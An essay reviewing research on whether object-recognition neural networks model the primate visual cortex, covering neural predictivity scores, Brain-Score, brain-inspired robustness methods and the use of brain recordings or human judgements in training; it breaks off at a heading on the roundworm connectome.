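The engineers who built AlexNet trained it on labelled photographs and used no brain recordings. Within two years, neuroscientists found they could use the activity inside such networks to predict how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex would respond to a picture. For a while, the predictions improved as the networks got better at recognising objects. This raised the hope that making networks more accurate would be enough to produce a model of the visual system.

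Most of this research concerns the inferotemporal (IT) cortex, the late part of the visual pathway where neural activity distinguishes objects. The pathway runs from the primary visual cortex (V1) through V2 and V4 to IT.

### How researchers measure likeness

A network's units don't correspond one to one with a monkey's neurons, so researchers can't compare them in pairs. They instead show the monkey and the network the same pictures, then look for a weighted sum of the network's units that comes closest to each neuron's response:

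predicted response = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + b

Here u₁ to uₙ are the outputs of the units in one layer, and the weights w and the constant b are the same for every picture. The researchers find the weights from some of the pictures by linear regression, a standard statistical method, without changing the network. They then use the weighted sum to predict the neuron's responses to the remaining pictures, and calculate the correlation, r, between the predicted and recorded responses. They need new pictures because a layer may have thousands of units, and with so many weights almost any network could fit the pictures used in the regression.

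They also have to allow for noise. A neuron responds a little differently each time the same picture appears, and no model can predict these random differences. Researchers therefore show each picture many times and average the responses. To find out how reliable the averages are, they compare half of the showings with the other half, and adjust for the smaller number in each half. The resulting reliability is the share of the variation in the averages that comes from the pictures rather than from noise. Even a perfect model could not have a correlation above the square root of this number, so the corrected score is:

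neural predictivity = r / √reliability

Suppose the correlation is 0.50 and the reliability is 0.64. A perfect model would reach √0.64 = 0.80, so the score is 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625. Some researchers report the square of this score, here 39 per cent, which is the share of the explainable variation that the model predicts.

The method can overstate how closely a network resembles the cortex. Regression picks out the units that help predict cortical responses and ignores the rest, so a layer can score well even if most of its units resemble nothing in the cortex.

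### The experiments of 2014

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 in two macaques. The monkeys saw 5,760 pictures of objects from eight categories, including boats, chairs and faces, each for a tenth of a second. The objects varied widely in size, position and angle, and appeared against unrelated backgrounds.

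The researchers also generated thousands of small convolutional networks, each with one to three layers and random filters. The rest of each network's design depended on 57 settings. They chose 2,016 of the networks at random. Another 2,043 came from an automatic search for designs that recognised objects well, and 1,876 from a search for designs that predicted IT well.

In all three groups, networks that were better at recognising objects tended to be better at predicting activity in the inferior temporal cortex (IT). The correlation between the two abilities was 0.55 in the random group and 0.78 in the group selected for recognition, even though the selection used no recordings from the monkeys.

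Yamins and colleagues then combined several networks into a larger one with four layers, and chose its design using pictures of different objects from those in the test. It recognised the test objects about as well as people did. Its top layer predicted 48.5 per cent of the explainable variation in IT, almost twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below matched V4 best, predicting 51.7 per cent of the explainable variation there. The layers were therefore in the same order as the cortical areas, although nobody had fitted either layer to the recordings before the final regression.

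Because IT neurons partly reflect an object's category, the researchers tested how well the correct category labels alone could predict the neurons' responses. The labels predicted responses in IT better than chance but clearly less well than the network did, and they predicted almost nothing in V4. The network must therefore have had more in common with the cortex than the ability to categorize objects correctly.

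Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, asked whether a simple classifier could recognise objects as well from a network's units as from IT neurons. They tested AlexNet, the four-layer network and a newer one by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus on 1,960 pictures. The recordings were noisy and covered only a tiny part of IT, so for a fair comparison the researchers kept only 80 units from each network and added a similar amount of noise. Zeiler and Fergus's network did about as well as 80 sites in IT, and AlexNet did slightly worse.

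None of the networks predicted all the explainable variation in IT. The monkeys' own V4 neurons predicted it about as well as the networks did, but not at the same sites. AlexNet's accuracy across IT sites closely matched that of Zeiler and Fergus's network (a correlation of 0.96), while V4's matched it much less closely (0.48). The two networks may therefore have been missing the same things.

### Brain-Score and the reversal

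In 2018 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues introduced Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by how well they match the primate visual system. Anyone can submit a network, and the site tests it on recordings that the submitter can't see. It usually finds the layer that best matches each brain area and reports that layer's noise-corrected score. It also tests behaviour, such as whether a network confuses the same pairs of objects that primates do.

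At first the rankings seemed to confirm the 2014 results. An early analysis found a correlation of 0.92 between networks' accuracy on ImageNet and how well they predicted IT, although the correlation was weaker among the best networks. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) found that the correlation had reversed among newer networks. In three sets of IT recordings on the Brain-Score site, the most accurate networks predicted the neurons' responses less well than some less accurate ones.

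The researchers then tested 135 networks on other recordings, from monkeys that had looked at different points in each picture. These recordings showed which parts of a picture made a neuron fire. A small ConvNeXt that classified 74.3 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly predicted the neurons' responses as well as a large ResNet that classified 84.9 per cent correctly. The neurons responded strongly to faces, to other objects and to things that usually appear near faces. In highly accurate networks, the units that best matched these neurons often responded to the background instead.

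These recordings came from fewer than a hundred neurons, in areas chosen because they respond to faces, and each monkey saw only 14 pictures. They would be weak evidence alone, but the trend also appeared in the Brain-Score data, which came from different pictures and neurons.

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, put the turning point at about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, where the best networks explained roughly half of the variation in IT. They also tested several hundred networks from a public library. Of these, 111 were as accurate as people and four were more accurate. One of those four, released in 2023, predicted IT no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

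The researchers think the networks found ways to recognise pictures that primates don't use. In an online game, people had marked the parts of each picture that helped them identify the object. The most accurate networks relied on different parts, including backgrounds, textures and watermarks. Using a watermark can help a network guess the right label, but it doesn't make the network work more like a monkey's visual system. When the researchers trained networks to use the same parts as people, the networks predicted IT better, so the problem probably came more from the training than from the architecture.

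Networks from a public library differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell what causes a trend. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, avoided this by training more than 600 networks themselves, varying the size of the network and the number of pictures. They fitted two curves to the results:

match with neurons = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

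match with behaviour = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

C is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations. The formulas give these scores:

| Operations used in training | Match with neurons | Match with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 10²¹ | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| No limit | 0.48 | 1.00 |

A thousand times more computation therefore improves the match with neurons only slightly but almost doubles the match with behaviour. Under the formula, the behaviour score approaches perfect as computation grows but never reaches it, and even a score of 0.9 would take around 10³² operations, far more than anyone has used to train a model. Gokce and Schrimpf also warn that the curves may not hold beyond the range they tested.

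They found a plateau where Linsley and colleagues had found a decline, perhaps because the two groups tested different networks. But both results contradict the earlier hope that networks would keep becoming better models of the cortex as they became more accurate.

### Different networks with similar scores

*Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well, After Training and Fitting* (Storrs et al., 2021) compared networks of nine designs with human brain scans. After training and fitting, all nine matched the scans equally well. The researchers concluded that the networks' shared design, a deep hierarchy of filters that each cover a small part of the image, probably mattered more than their differences.

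Vision transformers aren't built like the visual cortex, but they also match brain activity well. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (Baghel, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) compared six convolutional networks and two transformers with electrical activity recorded from ten people's scalps. The two types did about equally well in their early layers. In later layers, the transformers stayed close to their best while the convolutional networks did much worse, including one with layers named after the visual areas V1, V2, V4 and IT. Two transformers are too few to settle the matter, and scalp electrodes can't isolate activity in the IT cortex. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that only a network built like the cortex can match it.

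Networks can also differ greatly despite similar scores. In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) took 14 networks that predicted human brain scans about equally well and calculated tiny changes to pictures that would alter the predictions as much as possible. Changes that people could not see could push the predicted response of a face area far outside its normal range, while random changes of the same size had almost no effect. A change that fooled one network often had little effect on another, so the networks were probably using different features.

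McNeal and Ratan Murty assume that a real brain would hardly respond to such changes. That is plausible, but they did not scan anyone looking at the altered pictures. Networks trained to resist such changes were much more stable.

### What a good prediction can prove

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues argued in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022) that a network can predict neurons' responses well even if it detects different features, because many features occur together in ordinary photographs. Suppose a neuron responds to the shape of an elephant and a network's unit responds to wrinkled grey skin. Photographs of elephants contain both, so the unit will predict the neuron's responses well.

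Robert Geirhos and colleagues had already separated the two features by making pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. People usually identified a cat with an elephant's skin as a cat, while networks trained on ImageNet tended to label it an elephant. Bowers and his colleagues wanted researchers to rely more on controlled experiments like this and less on average scores over large sets of pictures. In their view, the networks explained very few of psychologists' findings about human vision.

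James DiCarlo, Daniel Yamins, Schrimpf and others replied that a model has to make predictions for any picture before anyone can test it properly, and that neural networks can do this. Researchers could add the psychological experiments to shared tests like Brain-Score. Another group, led by Tal Golan, argued that neural networks are a language for stating many different hypotheses, so one network's failure doesn't refute the approach. These are good reasons to keep using networks in research, but they don't show that a network with a high score works like the brain.

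Some experiments provide stronger evidence because they test whether a model can be used to control neurons. In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and DiCarlo used a network to design pictures that should strongly activate particular sites in a monkey's V4. Many of the sites responded more strongly to these artificial patterns than to any of the natural photographs the researchers had tried. Features that merely occur together in photographs can't easily explain this, so the network must have captured something about what makes those neurons fire.

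### Small models of single neurons

Even a network that perfectly predicted the visual cortex's responses might leave researchers with two systems they don't understand. Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Michigan Public (2026) that our understanding of these AI systems is "very impoverished", much like our understanding of the brain. In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex* (*Nature*, February 2026), he and his colleagues tried to simplify the models.

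Cowley's group began with a large model, with millions of adjustable numbers, that accurately predicted how neurons in macaque V4 respond to pictures. They then compressed it into models that were thousands of times simpler but still predicted the responses well, according to Carnegie Mellon University, where some of the team worked. These models were small enough for the group to examine what they were calculating. Cowley hopes that researchers will one day use pictures chosen to activate particular neurons to help rebuild synapses lost to Alzheimer's disease, as Samuel Diamond reports for Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, but nobody has shown that this would work.

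This case is relevant to the idea of copying the brain first and understanding it later. The large model reproduced the neurons' activity before its builders could explain how, and having the model helped them find simpler explanations. But it reproduced the responses of neurons in only one area of the cortex, which is far less than reproducing what a monkey can do with its whole visual system.

### Grid cells and the choice of training task

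If a network trained on a task comes to resemble part of the brain, researchers may conclude that the brain developed to perform that task. Research on grid cells shows how this reasoning can go wrong. A grid cell fires when an animal reaches any of several places that form a triangular grid. Several groups trained networks to track position from speed and direction, and found units that behaved like grid cells. This suggested that such cells arise naturally in any system that learns to navigate this way.

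In 2022 Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete tested whether networks trained to keep track of their position develop grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks with different settings. Almost 90 per cent learned the task, but only about 10 per cent of those developed anything like grid cells, even counting networks with a single such unit. Grid cells appeared mainly when the researchers trained the networks to produce particular kinds of output. The task itself didn't require those choices, and earlier researchers who made them already knew what grid cells looked like.

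Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had built some of the earlier networks, replied that their theory already predicted which settings would produce grids, and that it was unfair to count failures under the other settings. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it also means that learning to navigate isn't enough to produce grid cells. Someone has to add the right assumptions, and a person who already knows that the brain has grid cells can keep changing the assumptions until the network produces them.

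This criticism applies less to Yamins and colleagues, because they did not use the neural data to search for networks that recognized images well. But they too searched only among convolutional networks, whose structure was already partly based on the cortex.

### Learning the same task and copying the solution

Most of the studies described here test whether a machine that learns to solve the same problem as the brain arrives at a similar solution. They don't test whether copying the brain's solution gives a machine the same ability, which is what anyone who hopes to build general AI by copying the brain needs to show.

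There is reasonable evidence that learning the same task makes a network more like the cortex. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* (Cadena, Willeke and colleagues, 2024) compared 23 networks trained on different visual tasks, such as finding edges or working out the three-dimensional layout of a scene. The networks trained to classify what a picture showed predicted V4 responses best. The choice of task mattered less for V1, which does simpler processing that many visual tasks could use.

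But part of the resemblance existed before any training. Gokce and Schrimpf found that ResNets, which are convolutional networks, matched the neurons fairly well even with random weights, while vision transformers started with a much poorer match and needed more data to catch up. The ideas that engineers took from Hubel and Wiesel therefore gave convolutional networks a head start. The transformers' later progress is better evidence that learning can produce the resemblance, because they had less of it built in.

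Yamins and colleagues pointed out that a model which predicted IT perfectly would have to recognise objects well, because IT contains the information needed to do so. This is the argument for exact copies again. It does not guarantee that a network which predicts only half of the variation will recognise objects well, because the missing half might include much of what matters for recognition.

Their search through small networks gives a rough idea of how well an imperfect copy of the brain might perform. The best networks selected for recognising objects predicted IT as well as the best ones selected for predicting IT, and were better at recognising objects. All of these networks had random filters and at most three layers, so the result may not apply to larger networks trained directly on brain recordings.

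## Whether making recognition networks more brain-like improves them

A more direct test of copying the brain is to take a network that already recognises objects, make it more like a brain in one respect, and see whether it gets better. If its likeness to the brain is what helps it recognise objects, increasing that likeness should improve its performance.

A network can improve by classifying more ordinary pictures correctly, coping better with altered ones (robustness), or learning from fewer examples (data efficiency). Most of the gains from brain-like features have been in robustness, and some of those gains came with lower accuracy on ordinary pictures.

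### Adding recurrence

Convolutional networks normally pass signals in one direction, while the cortex is full of connections that loop back. In 2019 Jonas Kubilius, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues built some loops into a network called CORnet-S. It has four blocks, named after V1, V2, V4 and IT, and the last three feed their output back into themselves. The V4 block, for instance, runs four times:

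h₁ = F(x), h₂ = F(h₁), h₃ = F(h₂), h₄ = F(h₃)

Here x is the block's input and F is the calculation its layers perform, with the same weights each time.

CORnet-S classified about 73 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly with one guess and ranked first on Brain-Score. Despite its loops, it was less accurate than a standard 50-layer ResNet, which scored about 76 per cent but had far more layers. When Kubilius and his colleagues compared versions of their design, recurrence was the best predictor of both ImageNet accuracy and Brain-Score.

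It's hard to tell whether the loops or the added depth caused the improvement. A block that runs four times does the same calculation as four blocks in a row with identical weights, so adding loops also makes the network deeper, and ResNets had already shown that depth helps. A fair control would have the same effective depth but separate weights in each layer. The convolutional networks and transformers that later reached 88 to 90 per cent have no such loops.

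### A fixed model of V1

Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, started from a weakness of nearly all these networks. Someone who knows a network's weights can use backpropagation to find a tiny change to a picture that makes the network misclassify it. This is a white-box attack:

choose δ to make L(f(x + δ), y) as large as possible, with the size of δ at most ε

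The picture is x, its correct label is y, the network is f, its error is L, and ε limits the size of the change δ, which people usually can't see.

Among 30 networks, those that better predicted the responses of 102 neurons in macaque V1 also tended to be more accurate under weak attacks (a correlation of 0.85). So Dapello and colleagues built VOneNets by replacing the first layers of three existing networks with a fixed model of V1 and training the remaining layers as usual.

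The V1 model has three steps. First it applies filters known as Gabor filters, which are patches of light and dark stripes that fade out towards the edge:

g(x, y) = e^(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²) × cos(2πFx + φ)

This is a simple version with vertical stripes, where σ sets the size of the patch, F sets how fine the stripes are, and φ sets where they start. Dapello and colleagues drew these settings at random from published measurements of monkey neurons and kept them fixed during training.

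Next, half of the 512 channels behave like simple cells and output zero when the filter's result is negative. The other half behave like complex cells. Each combines the results, a and b, of two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart, and outputs roughly √(a² + b²). If a striped pattern gives a = 1 and b = 0, the output is 1. If the pattern shifts a little, a and b might become 0.6 and 0.8, but the output is still 1.

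Finally, the model adds random noise to imitate the variation in real neurons' responses. The variance of the noise equals the unit's output, so a unit with an output of 4 gets noise with a standard deviation of 2.

The table compares a 50-layer ResNet with three versions modified to be more robust. One uses adversarial training, which means training on pictures altered to fool the network. Another is trained on pictures with specially chosen noise and altered textures. The figures are the percentages of pictures classified correctly with one guess.

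| Network | Ordinary pictures | Attacked pictures | Corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet | 75.6 | 16.4 | 38.8 |
| With the V1 model | 71.7 | 51.1 | 40.0 |
| Adversarial training | 62.4 | 52.3 | 32.3 |
| Noise and altered textures | 74.1 | 17.3 | 52.6 |

The V1 model hardly helped with corrupted pictures, which have faults such as blur, snow or camera noise, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by almost four percentage points. It helped much more against attacks, where it nearly matched adversarial training without the extra computation. CORnet-S and AlexNet also became more robust with the V1 model in front. Without it, stronger attacks reduced the accuracy of all three networks almost to that of guessing, so the loops in CORnet-S gave it little protection.

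### Which part of V1 helped

Dapello and colleagues then removed parts of the V1 model one at a time. Without the noise, accuracy under attack fell by 30.6 points and accuracy on ordinary pictures rose by 2.6. But adding noise to an ordinary ResNet produced less than half of the improvement, so the noise apparently worked best in combination with the V1 filters. It helped mainly through its effect on training, since the network kept over half of its gain when the researchers switched the noise off during the attack.

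The monkey measurements seem to have mattered much less. Drawing the filter settings evenly from the biological range, instead of in the proportions found in monkeys, made no measurable difference under attack and lowered the score on corrupted pictures by about one point. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) argues the opposite, but it tested small pictures with 15 kinds of corruption, so the two results may not conflict. The measured proportions could help a little with corruption such as blur and snow without helping against attacks.

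The V1 model predicted monkey neurons about equally well with and without its noise, but it was far more robust with the noise. Neural predictivity therefore didn't reflect the component that contributed most to robustness, which is awkward for anyone who expects likeness to the brain to help in itself.

In *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, Su and Kempe (2022) replaced the monkey-based V1 model with a wavelet transform, a standard mathematical method for splitting a picture into patterns of different sizes and directions, and added the same amount of noise to every unit. They also used much stronger attacks, changing each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, while Dapello and colleagues had gone no higher than 1/255 for attacks of that kind. Under these attacks, on small pictures in ten categories, a network with the V1 model was right 9.5 per cent of the time, no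 better than guessing. The wavelet version was right 20.7 per cent of the time and an adversarially trained network 31.5 per cent. All three had similar accuracy on ordinary pictures.

The two noisy networks scored much higher against a second set of attacks. But the lower scores are more reliable, because a network's robustness depends on how well it withstands the most damaging attack.

Wavelets of this type are also striped patches at various angles, much like Gabor filters, so the control removed the measurements from monkeys but kept the basic idea that Hubel and Wiesel's work had suggested. I therefore wouldn't conclude that nothing in V1 is useful, but the control does show that engineers could have reached the same result without recording from any neurons.

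An even simpler change, smoothing the feature maps, worked as well for AlexNet. Networks often shrink these maps by skipping positions, which can turn fine detail into false coarse patterns, and smoothing the maps first prevents this. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* compared a smoothed AlexNet with one that had the V1 model, and found them about equally robust to attacks. It also made artificial pictures that produced nearly the same activity in a network as a natural picture did. People recognised far more of the pictures made from the smoothed network, so on this test it was more human-like than the network with the V1 model.

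The V1 model also doesn't reliably improve results when combined with other methods. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* put it in front of an AlexNet trained partly on blurred images. This was expected to improve shape recognition, but performance hardly changed.

Researchers are still adding biological features to networks. The survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024) describes a system that combines several V1 models, each suited to a particular attack or corruption. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) adds the stages of vision before the cortex. Adversarial training has also advanced. In 2023 Chang Liu and colleagues trained a large transformer this way, and it classified about 79 per cent of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly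 and about 60 per cent of attacked ones, with changes of up to 4/255.

### Contrast and night-time streets

A simpler approach copies the retina, whose output cells respond more to differences in light than to its absolute level. In *Improved Robustness from Biologically Inspired Sparse Contrast Representations* (2025), Stracke, Nimmermann and colleagues made five increasingly blurred copies of each picture and subtracted their average from the original. The result is close to zero on an even patch of road and large at the edge of a car. They gave these contrast pictures to networks that label every pixel of a street scene, training them on daytime streets and testing them on streets at night.

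Performance stayed about the same by day and improved at night. As a control, the experiment compared three ways of coding colour. One version recoded colours as the retina does, into opposing pairs such as red and green, another used only brightness, and a third kept the camera's ordinary red, green and blue. All three did better at night than the standard networks, so the retina's colour code wasn't necessary, and the contrast step was probably responsible. The improvement can be explained without biology, because darkness changes the brightness of a road much more than it changes where the kerb is.

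### Wiring from a mouse

The V1 model copies what neurons respond to. Prasanth and Tivnan (2026), in *BioNIC*, copied some of their wiring. They used MICrONS, a map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex with some 200,000 cells and 523 million connections, and took from it a single column of V1. The column's 1,183 excitatory neurons became units in four layers, and the map determined which units could connect:

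h = f((W ⊙ M) h′ + b)

Here h′ is the output of the previous layer, W holds the weights, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The mask M is 1 where the mouse has a connection and 0 where it has none. If a unit's weights are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.8 and its row of the mask is 1, 0, 1, the middle weight has no effect. Training still set the weights, so Prasanth and Tivnan copied where the connections were but not how strong they were. The network reduces the output of units that receive many inhibitory connections in the mouse, rather than giving inhibitory neurons their own units.

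The task was to sort small greyscale photographs of faces (48 × 48 pixels) into seven emotions, with 28,709 pictures for training and 7,178 for testing. People get about 65 per cent right, and the best single network that Prasanth and Tivnan cite gets 73 per cent. BioNIC averaged 59.8 per cent over three training runs, and a plain convolutional network with slightly fewer weights averaged 60.2 per cent.

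They then removed one component at a time:

| Component removed | Their classification | Points of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation | Functional | 22.82 |
| Convolutional layers | Functional | 12.14 |
| Layer normalisation | Functional | 9.12 |
| Label smoothing | Functional | 2.16 |
| Gradual reduction of the learning rate | Functional | 1.01 |
| Wiring mask from the mouse | Structural | 1.01 |
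| Connections within a layer | Structural | 0.60 |
| Inhibition between neighbours | Structural | 0.24 |
| Inhibition based on the wiring map | Structural | 0.12 |

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the pictures, in this case cropped, tilted, mirrored, or made lighter or darker. It mattered about 23 times as much as the most useful structural feature. Prasanth and Tivnan count it as biological because animals see things from many angles and in all kinds of light, but at most it imitates an animal's experience rather than its brain. LeCun and colleagues were already distorting images of digits in 1998 to stop a network memorising its examples, and the reason this works can be explained without reference to the brain.

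The ratio of 23 also depends on how one sorts the components. Convolution determines which units connect to which, and it's the feature here most clearly inspired by the visual cortex. If it counts as structural, it becomes the most useful structural feature, worth 12 points, and the ratio drops to about two.

The one-point gain from the mouse's wiring is small, given that accuracy without the mask varied by about half a point between runs. Removing the mask also gives the network many more connections, so testing whether it matters which connections a mouse has would require comparing the real mask with a shuffled one that has the same number. The later work on flies makes comparisons of this kind.

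Another detailed model of V1 did show an advantage. *A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex* trained the model and some convolutional networks on clean handwritten digits from MNIST, then tested them on noisy ones. The V1 model performed much better, and training the convolutional networks with dropout didn't close the gap. But digits are about the easiest test there is, so this result is weak evidence about performance on photographs.

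### Learning from what people look at

If varied experience helps so much, a network might gain from experience more like a person's. Schaumlöffel and colleagues, whose networks learned from months of head-camera video, tested two features of human vision. People see sharply only near the centre of their gaze, so the researchers cropped each frame around the place where the wearer was looking. They had real eye-tracking for only 45 of the 3,670 hours, and used another network to predict the rest. And because what people see usually changes slowly, they used a slowness rule that favours similar outputs for frames up to a few seconds apart:

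loss = −log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / Σ e^(s/τ) ]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the network's outputs for two frames close in time, and the sum covers the similarities between one of those outputs and the outputs for all the frames in the batch. The constant τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between high and low similarities.

The comparison networks learned from whole frames without the slowness rule. These are the changes in average accuracy, in percentage points:

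| Type of recognition | ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| General categories, such as car or banana | +1.3 | +0.5 |
| Fine distinctions, such as models of car | +4.6 | +1.0 |
| A particular object from a new angle or on a new background | +8.0 | +3.2 |
| Scenes, such as a kitchen or a beach | −0.1 | −4.7 |

Those averages combine the effects of two changes, which the researchers also tested separately. A medium-sized crop made the ResNet rely more on the object and less on the background, a tendency that Linsley and colleagues found missing in highly accurate networks. A wider view helped with scenes. Learning across time helped with most tasks, but not with general categories in the transformer.

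The study compared crops around the gaze with crops from the middle of the frame to check whether it mattered where people looked. For particular objects, following the gaze added about four points for the ResNet and one for the transformer. For general categories, it added less than half a point for either. A person wearing a camera tends to turn their head towards whatever they're looking at, so a crop from the middle may already contain most of what matters.

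The gains in data efficiency are real but fairly small. With only 1 per cent of ImageNet's labels, the ResNet's accuracy rose from 19.2 to 20.3 per cent. Even with five guesses, the networks trained this way barely pass 40 per cent on that test, against about 90 per cent for people. Cropping is also a crude version of human sight, which fades gradually away from the centre. *Foveated Retinotopy Improves Classification and Localization in Convolutional Neural Networks* uses a more retina-like picture and tests it on rotations and zooms, which are much more common for a moving animal than white-box attacks.

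### Training on recordings

The most literal way to copy a brain's activity is to reward the network for having the same activity. In 2019 Zhe Li and colleagues did this with recordings from the visual cortex of mice. Their method was to compare pairs of pictures. If two pictures produce similar activity in the mouse, they should produce similar activity in the network. In simplified form:

total loss = classification loss + α × Σ (s_network − s_brain)²

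The sum runs over pairs of pictures, s is the similarity between the patterns of activity that the two pictures produce, and α sets how much weight matching the brain gets. Suppose the similarity is 0.8 in the mouse and 0.5 in the network for one pair, and 0.2 and 0.4 for another. The penalty is 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.13, and backpropagation can reduce it like any other error.

Dapello and colleagues report that this made the networks more robust to noise and attacks on small grey pictures. Later, Shahd Safarani and colleagues trained a network to classify pictures and predict macaque V1 responses at the same time. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* says this network coped better with corrupted pictures. *Monkey upload* argues that V1 is a noisy target because its neurons react to the slightest change in a picture, and matches several areas of the macaque's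 visual system instead.

These experiments are close to blind imitation, since the researchers don't have to know which features of the activity are useful, and they don't find out afterwards. Dapello and colleagues made this criticism of the mouse experiment, and pointed out that mice see much less sharply than monkeys. This makes it less likely that the networks gained from some special skill mice have at recognising objects.

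In 2020, Callie Federer and colleagues trained networks to classify objects while imitating recordings from monkey visual cortex, and accuracy improved modestly. As a control, they replaced the recordings with random data that had the same overall statistics, and accuracy also improved. The networks seem to have benefited from being pushed towards a certain kind of activity, whether or not that activity reflected how a monkey sees the pictures.

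Li and others proposed a more specific explanation in 2023. They found that networks trained to match the mouse brain relied more on coarse patterns and less on fine detail, which attacks often alter. Simply blurring the pictures also gave some protection. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) argues that this can't be the full explanation for networks guided by neural recordings.

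All of this work is limited by a shortage of brain data. Yamins and colleagues used IT recordings with 967,680 averaged responses, while a 50-layer ResNet has about 25 million weights. Their 5,760 pictures can form 16.6 million pairs, but pairing them adds no new measurements. With so little data, brain recordings can only slightly adjust a network that learns mostly from labels.

### Gwern's proposal

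The writer Gwern Branwen thinks this approach could go much further. In *WBE and DRL* (2018), he describes a middle way between whole brain emulation (WBE) and training networks from scratch, an idea he credits to an online commentator called starspawn0. It uses brain signals as extra training data, with the aim of learning what brains have in common.

He suggests showing a set of pictures to many people while recording their brains. A "seed" network would train to match one person's activity, then another's, and each step would adjust the seed so that it could quickly learn to match anybody's. He hopes the network would learn the general method that each brain uses in its own way, and could then learn new tasks from few examples. The signals could come from brain scanners, scalp electrodes (EEG), or eye-tracking in virtual-reality headsets, which might one day supply thousands of hours of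 data almost for free.

Gwern calls this "a highly marginal approach" and suspects that more ordinary data would usually work better, but he was impressed that the early experiments worked at all. In one that he lists, Ruth Fong, Walter Scheirer and David Cox used brain scans to decide which training pictures a classifier should weight most heavily. The gains were large with older, weaker features designed by hand and smaller with those of a convolutional network.

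Another experiment on his list probably didn't work. Concetto Spampinato and colleagues reported in 2016 that a classifier could tell from EEG which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at, and they used those signals to help a network classify pictures. But they had shown all the pictures of one kind together. Ren Li and colleagues later found that the classifier could succeed by recognising slow changes in the signal over time, which have nothing to do with the pictures. When Li's team showed the pictures in random order, accuracy fell to about chance.

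Researchers who copy the brain without understanding it are especially likely to miss a mistake like this, because they don't know which part of the signal should matter.

Gwern expects that a network that imitates brains could produce general AI before full brain emulation does, because it would need far less scanning and computing power. His argument doesn't depend on any of these experiments. It seems right as a comparison with emulation, but it gives no reason to think that using brain signals would work better than simply training on more pictures and text.

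### Human judgements of similarity

People can also report how they perceive a picture, which is much cheaper than recording their brain activity. Researchers led by Martin Hebart collected about 4.7 million judgments of which of three objects was the odd one out. Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues used these judgments in 2023 to adjust networks that had already learned to recognise images.

If someone picks c as the odd one out, they have judged a and b to be the most similar pair. The network's probability of agreeing is:

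p = e^(s_ab) / (e^(s_ab) + e^(s_ac) + e^(s_bc))

The loss is −log p. With similarities of 1.5 for a and b, 0.5 for a and c, and 0 for b and c, the probability is 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65 + 1) = 0.63 and the loss is 0.46. Training changes how the network's outputs combine so that the pair people chose becomes more similar.

Adjusting the networks naively made them agree better with people but perform worse at other tasks. It arranged broad groups such as animals and vehicles more as people do, but scrambled the fine differences within each group. Muttenthaler and his colleagues added a second term to the loss that kept each picture's close neighbours where they were. The adjusted networks were then considerably better at learning new categories from a few examples and at spotting pictures that didn't belong. Learning from fewer examples is a gain in data efficiency, which the V1 models had not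 offered. But greater likeness to people isn't always better, since imitating them more closely worsened performance on other tasks until the researchers protected the fine distinctions the networks already made well.

Later work has found similar benefits on other tasks. In 2024 Shobhita Sundaram and colleagues trained networks on people's judgements of which of two pictures looked more like a third. The networks improved at counting objects and estimating depth, among other things.

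Muttenthaler and another group then addressed the limited supply of human answers in a 2025 paper in *Nature*. They trained a "teacher" network to imitate people's judgements, used it to judge a much larger set of pictures, and trained other networks on the results. Those networks matched people's judgements more closely, learned more from few examples and performed better on unfamiliar kinds of picture.

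This may not reveal anything special about the brain. Most tests of recognition use categories that people invented, so a network that groups things as people do has an advantage. Researchers could check this by replacing the judgements with an existing catalogue of concepts, such as WordNet, which lists dogs under animals. If that worked as well, the networks would be benefiting from human categories that people had already written down.

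## Copying a wiring diagram: the worm and the fruit fly

Prasanth and Tivnan took the wiring of one column of a mouse's visual cortex and trained it to read emotions in human faces, a task mice don't perform. A fairer test of blind imitation would copy an animal's whole nervous system and check whether the copy behaves like the animal. Researchers can now try this with a roundworm and a fruit fly because they have a nearly complete connectome for each.

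### A worm with 302 neurons

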